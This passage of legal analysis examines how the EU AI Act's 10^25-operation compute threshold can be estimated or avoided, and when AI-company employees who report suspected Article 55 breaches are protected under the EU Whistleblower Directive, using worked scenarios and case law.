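A company can estimate in advance whether a training run will cross the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A common formula estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text in the training data). The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it.

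Suppose the evaluator's company first planned a model with 400 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of training data. This would have needed 6 × 4×10^11 × 5×10^12 = 1.2×10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. An executive writes that the company should "stay out of Article 55", and the team cuts the data to 4 trillion tokens:

6 × 4×10^11 × 4×10^12 = 9.6×10^24

The new total is 4% below the threshold. The executive's motive is plain from the email, but it does not make the plan an abuse, because the company really did train the model on less data and the lower figure is not artificial. The plan is closer to the choice that *Halifax* allows, where a business arranges its affairs to pay less tax. The legislature also foresaw that some dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and it let the Commission designate them. Even on the broad reading, this plan would be hard to treat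 as a breach, since a threshold has little use if a company must behave as though it had crossed it.

The company then uses another 10^24 operations. If they count, the total is 1.06×10^25, 6% above the threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes computation intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by another model). The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 build on this, but appear to exclude the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

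| Use of the further 10^24 operations | Total that counts | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the finished model | 9.6×10^24 | None from the compute alone |
| Fine-tuning by the company | 1.06×10^25 | First limb, if the company does not notify the Commission |
| Synthetic data that the company keeps private | 1.06×10^25 | First limb, if the company does not notify the Commission |
| Synthetic data that the company publishes just before training | 9.6×10^24, if public data is exempt | Second limb, if the company published it only to lower the total |
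| Fine-tuning by a subsidiary | 9.6×10^24 on paper | First limb if the subsidiary acts for the company, otherwise possibly the second |

Publishing the data could be an abuse in the Court's sense. An exemption for public data makes sense because a company that downloads a data set cannot know how much computation went into it. This company does know, because it did the work itself. If it puts the data on an obscure website the day before it starts training and takes it down later that week, it has created the conditions for the exemption artificially. The claim of abuse is weak if the company publishes useful data and leaves it up for other researchers, because it then has an ordinary reason to publish.

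The subsidiary takes advantage of the rule that another company's modification creates a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The parent used 9.6×10^24 operations, so the limit is 3.2×10^24, and the subsidiary stays below it. Formally, the parent's model is below the threshold and the subsidiary has not made a new model, although the model that reaches customers took 1.06×10^25 operations to train. The Commission would probably not need the abuse doctrine here, because the definition of a provider includes a company that "has" a model developed. If the subsidiary works on the parent's instructions, all of the compute is attributed to the parent. The parent must then notify the Commission, and failing to do so is unlawful.

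The estimate can also depend on the method of counting. The guidelines allow a company to estimate compute from the model's design, using the formula, or from the hardware. Suppose the company used 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and they ran at 40% of that speed on average. The hardware estimate is then 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6×10^6, or about 1.04×10^25 operations. This is above the threshold, although the formula gave a figure below it for the same training run.

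The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, and the two estimates differ by much less than that. A company that uses the formula for all its models, including this one, has done nothing artificial. An employee has a stronger case if the company calculated both figures, had good reason to think the higher one more accurate and kept only the lower one. She could then report under the first limb that the company knew its model had crossed the threshold and did not notify the Commission. If the company could defend the lower figure as a permitted estimate, she could rely on the second limb instead.

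These calculations concern only the presumption. If the company's own tests show that the model matches the most advanced models, it belongs in the systemic-risk class even at 9.6×10^24 operations. An employee who has seen those results can report that the company has a systemic-risk model and has neither notified the Commission nor carried out the duties in Article 55. She does not need to prove why the company cut the training data.

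## Reasonable grounds: what the reporting person must believe and show

To be protected under Article 6(1)(a) of the European Union's Directive, a reporting person needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of reporting and fell within the Directive's scope. An employee who reports that her company used more compute than it declared therefore doesn't automatically lose protection if she is wrong about the figures or the rule.

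### A belief about facts and a belief about scope

Suppose the evaluator reports on Monday that nobody has tested the new filter, and on Thursday a colleague finds the test results in a folder the evaluator could not open. Under recital 32, a court considers the circumstances and the information available to her when she reported, so the discovery does not make her belief unreasonable. If she invented an accusation that later turned out to be true, she has no protection on the wording of Article 6, because she had no grounds for the accusation when she reported.

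It is less clear how the test applies to a suspicion, which also counts as information on breaches but is not simply true or false. Separating what the reporting person saw from what she concluded helps. If she writes that the results folder is empty and that she therefore suspects nobody ran the tests, she needs good reason to believe that the folder is empty, and a sensible person must be able to draw the same conclusion from that fact.

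An employer could argue that Article 6 excuses only mistakes of law about the Directive's scope, such as whether it covers the AI Act, and that a report is protected only if the company actually infringed Article 55 of that Act. The best answer is Recital 43, which extends protection to people who report conduct that they have "reasonable grounds to consider as breaches". Those words would be pointless if only actual breaches counted.

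### Honesty, rumour and motive

Recital 32 denies protection to people who knowingly report wrong or misleading information, and preserves it for those who make an honest mistake. Many real cases fall between the two. A tester may sincerely believe that a safeguard is missing when a two-minute look at the release notes would have shown her that it exists. Her sincerity alone is not enough, because Article 6 requires reasonable grounds. However, Article 23 of the Directive requires member states to penalise only people who knowingly report false information, not those who are careless.

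Recital 43 also excludes unsubstantiated rumours. If the evaluator hears at lunch that "nobody really tested the thing", that is a rumour unless the speaker was the person due to run the tests. That person is a witness, even though the evaluator's information is second-hand. A rumour can also lead her to evidence. If she finds two blank weeks in the test calendar and sees that the computers booked for the tests stood idle, she has a reasonable suspicion that depends little on the lunch conversation.

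The reporter's motives are irrelevant under recital 32. An engineer who reports a missing safeguard two days after losing a promotion has the same protection as a colleague who acts out of conscience. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, has treated the whistleblower's good faith as one of six factors since *Guja v Moldova* (2008), according to the *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence* (Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans).

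Employers will probably raise motive anyway. In *Dougan and Clarke v Lifeline Ambulances*, an Irish case from 2016 that Abazi and colleagues describe, the company claimed that two managers had reported it to the tax authorities only to protect their own jobs. The court nevertheless ordered the company to continue their contracts until the dispute ended. Motive can still be evidence of what a person believed. If the engineer wrote to a friend that he would "find something to pin on them", a court may doubt that he believed his own report.

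### Mistakes of fact

The Court of Justice has not yet explained how careful a reporting person must be. In *Himov* (C-114/25), a national court asked it what "reasonable grounds" means, but Abazi and colleagues note that the Court indicated the request was manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information. For now, the most useful decisions come from the European Court of Human Rights and national courts, which apply similar tests rather than Article 6 itself.

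In *Gawlik v Liechtenstein* (2021), a senior hospital doctor read electronic patient files, suspected that his superior was practising euthanasia, and went to the prosecutor. The paper files, which he could have consulted, showed that the patients had received proper palliative care. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that he had no improper motive but found that his dismissal did not violate his freedom of expression, because he had made a very grave accusation without checking it as carefully as he could.

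The Directive does not expressly require a reporter to verify anything. But the "information available" to her under recital 32 could mean either what she already knew or what she could easily have looked up. *Gawlik* supports the second meaning. If the evaluator reports that the biological evaluation never took place, although the results were in a shared folder she uses every day, a court may find that she had no reasonable grounds. If an outside laboratory ran the evaluation and only three managers knew, her mistake is easy to excuse.

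Checking can also be risky. The head of testing may be the only person who can confirm that the tests took place, and if asked, would guess that a report was coming and might tidy up the files. A court should expect less checking in that situation. It should also expect less from a person who reports confidentially to the compliance department than from one who accuses a named colleague of a crime, because a mistaken confidential report does less damage.

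### Mistakes of law

A reporting person may have every fact right and still be wrong about the law. Suppose an engineer reports during training that nobody has assessed the model's risks, and the Court of Justice later rules that Article 55 does not apply before release. His belief that it did apply was reasonable when he reported, because it matched the Commission's guidelines. Contrary advice from the company's lawyers would not make it unreasonable to agree with the regulator.

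The English Court of Appeal dealt with this kind of mistake in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). A lecturer had reported a colleague for what he took to be incitement to racial hatred. The remarks concerned religion, and incitement to religious hatred was not yet a crime. The court held that a worker can reasonably believe that someone has committed an offence even if no such offence exists. The decision does not bind any court in the EU, but the English statute also requires a reasonable belief, and the reasoning fits recital 43 well.

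Unsettled law therefore makes it harder to establish a breach but easier to defend a belief that one occurred. An employee may think that a lawful but lax safeguard defeats the purpose of Article 55. Her belief relies on the weaker reading of the Directive's second limb, but she probably has reasonable grounds for it until a court rejects that reading, which none has done. Once the Court of Justice has settled a point, a person who knows of the judgment and ignores it will find it much harder to show reasonable grounds.

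A legal mistake is harder to excuse when the reporting person has the training or information to avoid it. A company lawyer who reports a departure from the Code of Practice as an infringement in itself should know that the Code is voluntary. An engineer might be excused for the same mistake, since even published legal analyses overstate the Code's effect. He might also be excused for not knowing that the model was first released in June 2025, which gives the company until August 2027 to comply. But if the compliance department sends him the release date and explains the deadline, he needs some reason to think the explanation is wrong before he reports the same complaint elsewhere.

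### Disagreements between experts

When competent people disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, each side can usually have reasonable grounds for its view. An evaluator who thinks a filter falls short of Article 55 can therefore be protected even if a court would find that the company made a proper effort.

The reporting person must believe that the company has fallen short of what the law requires, not merely that she would have decided differently. This answers the objection employers will raise, that every technical argument would become a protected report. For example, "They released it knowing that simple rewording defeats the filter" describes a possible breach, while "I would have waited another month, but I can see why they didn't" is an opinion about management. If her notes from the time contain only the opinion, she will struggle to persuade a court that she believed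 there was a breach.

An AI evaluator's expertise can count for or against her. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the British Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a healthy patient who dies during a routine operation. A layperson might reasonably suspect that somebody broke a duty, while an experienced surgeon who knows the risks might have no reason to. Courts will probably apply the same reasoning to AI evaluators, taking their technical judgement more seriously than a receptionist's but also expecting them to know the limits of their tests. An evaluator's expertise in testing is no reason to expect her to assess the law as a lawyer would.

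A specialist also has more opportunity to mislead. An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to get past a filter than one whose account the company suspends after a few blocked requests. An evaluator who does not know about the suspensions can honestly report the higher success rate. If she knows about them and leaves them out, she may be knowingly reporting misleading information, even though her arithmetic is correct. She should give both figures and explain why she thinks the lower one is still too high.

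### What the reporter has to prove

Under Article 21(5) of the Directive, once a reporter establishes that she made a report and suffered a detriment, such as dismissal, her employer must justify the measure taken against her. EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Landmark Whistleblower Case Shows the Unfolding Potential of EU Whistleblowing Directive* reports that the former head of the Czech railway authority won against the government because of this reversed burden of proof.

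Article 21(5) does not settle who has to prove that the reporting person had reasonable grounds. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act presumes that a disclosure qualifies for protection until the employer proves otherwise. In other countries, she should be ready to prove her grounds herself. Courts also make mistakes about the burden. Abazi and colleagues criticise an Irish judge for requiring a police officer who sought interim relief to prove a connection between his reports and his treatment (*O'Reilly v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, November 2025).

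The best evidence of a reasonable belief dates from before the report. Koivula and Koch recommend a chronological timeline that includes any attempts to raise the problem internally. An unanswered email asking whether another team has added a safeguard is particularly useful because it shows the evaluator tried to check. Koivula and Koch also mention Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. If two outside experts share the evaluator's concern, her employer will find it harder to call it unreasonable.

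The Directive applies a separate test to confidential material. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains that a reporter is not liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The evaluator can probably justify attaching her test results and the release decision. If she also attaches the model's entire source code, she may have reasonable grounds for her report but not for disclosing all of that material.

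### Who judges the belief

Only the Commission can enforce Article 55, but it does not hear employment disputes. If the company dismisses the evaluator, she goes to a national court, which must decide whether her belief was reasonable. The employer may argue that the court must wait for the Commission to decide whether there was an infringement, because otherwise the court would itself be enforcing the AI Act.

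The court does not have to wait for an authority to find a breach before it decides whether the employee is protected. Article 6 does not mention such a finding, and the Directive also covers reports of breaches that are only very likely to occur, where there may never be a breach to find. The court decides only whether the employee had good enough reasons for what she reported. It cannot fine the provider under the AI Act or order it to change the model. If protection depended on a Commission decision, a dismissed employee could wait years for one, and many would never get one because the AI Office is small and will not pursue every case.

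The court still has to form some view of what Article 55 requires in order to judge whether a belief about it was reasonable. If the Commission has already taken a decision, the court should not contradict it. The Court of Justice established that rule for competition law in *Masterfoods* (2000), and it would presumably apply here. But a court can accept that the company complied and still find that the evaluator had reasonable grounds to think it had not.

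A national court that is unsure about EU law can refer a question to the Court of Justice. A court whose decision cannot be appealed must normally do so if it needs the answer and the answer is not obvious. In many whistleblower cases, the court will not need the answer. If the engineer reasonably believed that Article 55 applies during training, the court can rule for him without deciding whether he was right.

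A reference makes more sense when the result depends on the Directive itself. For example, the court may need to know whether a reporter has a duty to verify her information, or whether Article 87 extends the Directive to the AI Act although the Annex does not list it. Belgium's Constitutional Court has already referred a question about the Directive and professional secrecy (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Grondwettelijk Hof (Belgium)*, 2025). After *Himov*, a court referring a question about reasonable grounds would do well to set out in detail what the employee knew and when. The answer usually takes well over a year, so an employee without a salary may prefer a judge who feels able to decide without a reference.

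### National lists of covered laws

The court will apply its own country's whistleblower statute, and some of these statutes list the EU laws they cover. All 27 member states have passed a whistleblower statute, but none fully complies with the Directive, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026).

Germany has added breaches of the AI Act to those covered by its whistleblower statute, the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*. The statute already covered crimes, some conduct punishable by a fine, and breaches of rules in named fields such as money laundering, but breaches of Article 55 did not fit easily into any of these categories. The amending law, published in the federal gazette on 28 July (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes no exception for the rules on general-purpose models. The change took effect the next day, four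 days before Article 87 began to apply.

Ireland does not seem to have made a similar change. The Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing by the Irish parliament, lists four statutes that the bill would amend, and the Protected Disclosures Act is not among them. The bill has since become the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026).

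The omission matters less in Ireland than it would in Germany. Section 5(3)(b) of the Protected Disclosures Act, as Abazi and colleagues quote it, covers an actual or "likely" failure to comply with "any legal obligation" except one under the worker's own contract. The mitigation duty is a legal obligation, so an evaluator in Dublin does not need the AI Act to be on a list. She might need it to be listed if a company follows the letter of the AI Act but defeats its purpose, because the company has then arguably complied with its legal obligations.

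Irish law may protect her even if the danger she reports involves no breach of law. Section 5(3)(d) covers danger to the health or safety of "any individual". In *Baranya v Rosderra Irish Meats* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a butcher's complaint about pain caused by his work could qualify, and that the dangerous practice did not have to breach a legal obligation. A model that helps people attack hospital networks could endanger many individuals, although the link between the model and the harm is less direct than the link between the butcher's work and his pain.

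If a state's closed list of reportable breaches omits the AI Act, an employee there can first rely on Article 6 of the Directive, which requires only reasonable grounds to believe that her information fell within the Directive's scope. The text of Article 87 gives her excellent grounds for that belief. The German statute expressly protects a reporter who had sufficient reason to think it covered the breach, so an employee in Germany might have succeeded even without the July amendment. The argument is weaker if the national statute protects only reports that actually fall within its list.

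She could also argue that the AI Act is already covered as a product-safety law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, takes this view in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The argument is weak for Article 55, but the fact that specialists published it helps to show that her belief was reasonable.

Freedom of expression offers another way to fill the gap. Claeys & Engels' *Protection of whistleblowers in the private sector before the European Directive 2019/1937* reports that a Brussels labour court recognised a private-sector project coordinator as a whistleblower in January 2023. The court relied on European case law, a Council of Europe recommendation and a company agreement, and found his dismissal abusive. This route is still less predictable than the Directive.

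If all of this fails, she may be able to claim compensation from the state. Colneric, a former judge of the Court of Justice, discusses this liability in a chapter on national laws that fall short of a directive. The claimant must show that the EU rule gives her rights, that the state's breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused her loss. If she wins, the state pays her damages, but the company does not have to give her back her job.

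### Reports that the AI Office accepts but the Directive may not protect

The European Commission describes the AI Office's whistleblower tool as a way to report "harmful practices or other violations" of the AI Act. The word "other" suggests that the harmful practices are themselves violations, so this wording may be only slightly wider than the Directive's. The November 2025 invitation, which AIWI quotes, was clearly wider, covering possible violations and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust".

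An employee might report that her company designs its chatbot to keep lonely users talking late into the night, which she considers harmful, though she knows of no rule against it. The AI Office can read and answer her report, and AIWI expects the Office to give feedback even to people who do not qualify for protection. But if her employer finds out and dismisses her, the Directive does not protect her, because she did not believe she was reporting a breach.

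An engineer might argue that the Commission's official invitation led her to think the law protected her. That could help if she mistakenly believed the practice was a violation, since a regulator's request for such reports makes the mistake easier to understand, but not if she knew the practice was lawful. The employer is also not responsible for the invitation's wording.

Anonymity is then her main safeguard. The tool lets her send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving her name. Under Article 6(3) of the Directive, an anonymous reporter whose employer later identifies her has the same protection as any other reporter if she meets the conditions in Article 6(1). She may therefore want to check, before sending the report, whether the facts also suggest a breach, for instance because the company noticed serious harm to users' health and never assessed it as a possible systemic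 risk.

### An engineer whose employer turns out to have complied

An engineer reports to the AI Office in October 2026 that his company has released a systemic-risk model without any safeguard against network attacks. He has read the release file, which mentions none, and has asked the release manager, who did not reply. In June 2027 the AI Office concludes that the company complied with Article 55, because another team had been checking customers' identities and monitoring their accounts since the release. The company dismisses the engineer in July for making a false accusation.

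The engineer should win. He was wrong, but he had looked in the obvious place and asked the obvious person, and nothing available to him in October pointed to the other team's work. The AI Office's decision on whether the company had mitigated the risk does not settle what he had reason to believe eight months earlier, which is what the national court has to decide. The company has also admitted that it dismissed him because of the report, since it gave the accusation as its reason.

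The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar case in 2011, recounted in a research paper by the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025). A nurse filed a criminal complaint about conditions in a care home, and her employer dismissed her. Prosecutors closed their investigation of the operator, but the court still ruled in her favour because a person who complains in good faith cannot be expected to foresee whether an investigation will lead to charges. The same reasoning fits an engineer who cannot foresee how the AI Office will assess a set of safeguards.

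The reasons for the AI Office's conclusion can still matter. If the Office found that the safeguards were weak but just sufficient, it has practically confirmed that the engineer's concern was reasonable. If its file shows that he attended the meeting where the other team presented the identity checks, he has to explain why he reported that there was no safeguard at all. He may have forgotten the meeting, or he may have thought the checks were useless, in which case he should have said so in his report.

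If he reports the same facts again in August 2027, he will already know about the other safeguards and the AI Office's conclusion. Without something new, such as evidence that the identity checks accept forged passports, he can hardly claim reasonable grounds for the second report. The company is still not allowed to punish him for the first one.
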